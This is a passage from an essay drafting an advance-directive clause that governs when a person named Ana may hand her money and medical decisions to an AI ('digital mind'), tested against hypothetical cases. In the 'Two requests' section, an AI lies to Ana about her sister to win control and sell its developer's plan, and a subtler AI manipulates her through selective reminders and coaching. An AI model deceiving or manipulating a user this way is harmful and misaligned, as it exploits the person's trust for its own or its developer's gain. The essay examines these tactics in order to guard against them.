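The statement doesn't specify who decides whether either condition holds. This omission is reasonable in a one-sentence petition but would be a serious fault in a law. A law could name a scientific panel, exclude anyone with a financial stake from it, and require two public votes several years apart. It could not realistically require a whole electorate to spend a month away from AI before voting.

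### A draft for Ana

Ana can take that month. Her clause might read as follows:

1. **Request.** Ana may ask for a digital mind to take over decisions about her money or medical care. She gives the request and her reasons to her lawyer in person, and the lawyer sends her sister the full text that day. She may start one request every six months.
2. **Wait.** Nothing changes for 60 days. For the last 30, Ana does not use any digital mind. Her bank pays her regular bills and her old friend helps with the rest. If she would rather not take the break, she waits 180 days instead.
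3. **Confirmation.** At the end of the wait, Ana meets the lawyer alone. The lawyer reads out the reasons she gave when she signed the directive. The request lapses unless she repeats it within two weeks.
4. **Decision.** The lawyer must agree unless the digital mind or its developer misled Ana about something that mattered to her request and stood to gain by it. In that case, the lawyer tells her in writing what was false. If she still wants the release 30 days later, the lawyer must agree. Her sister may give evidence but has no vote.
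5. **Extent.** A release lasts one year. For the first three months it covers only regular bills and medical paperwork. After that it covers the other decisions Ana asked to hand over, but the digital mind may not move more than $5,000 in total that year, beyond regular bills, without the lawyer's signature. If Ana becomes unable to make medical decisions, they pass to her sister or another person she has named.
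6. **Return.** Ana may end a release on any day by telling her lawyer, her sister or her bank. Nobody can waive this right, including Ana.
7. **Changes and expiry.** Ana may replace the lawyer, change this clause or cancel the directive with one year's notice. The directive ends five years after she signed it unless she renews it, and the lawyer reminds her three months before.

The lawyer doesn't have to decide which choice better expresses Ana's values, as Franklin-Hall's test would require. A lawyer who sees her twice a year would probably judge that badly, and a mistaken release lasts only a year. Item 7 stops the digital mind from getting her to swap lawyers the week before a request. It also means the directive can bind a determined Ana for at most a year, much less than she may have wanted when she signed.

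### Two requests

Suppose Ana's sister sends an insurance claim and the insurer loses it. The digital mind tells Ana that her sister forgot to send it and cost her $3,000, and that its developer's $40-a-month plan would have prevented this. Ana asks for release, takes the month away and comes back just as angry. The lawyer phones the insurer, learns what happened and refuses. Ana may drop the request once she knows the truth. If she doesn't, she gets her release about three months after she first asked.

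A more patient system could avoid lying by reminding Ana only of her sister's lapses, then helping her rehearse for the meeting with the lawyer. Ana would get her release after 60 days. The clause would still limit what the system could do with her money, and she could take everything back the next morning. But if she was content, she probably never would, and might renew the release every year.

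Suppose the request is legitimate. Ana's sister has moved abroad and often takes a week to reply. The digital mind has noticed that two of Ana's medicines are dangerous together, and her doctor has confirmed it. Ana can change the medicines at once, because her doctor follows her current wishes. But she would have to wait the same 60 days for her release, half of them without the digital mind's help. If the digital mind had also made an honest mistake about her sister, and the lawyer took it for a lie, she would wait another 30 days.

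Ana could fairly complain about spending a month without the system that caught the problem with her medicines. She could keep using it by choosing the 180-day wait, but then her sister would make the decisions from abroad for another four months.
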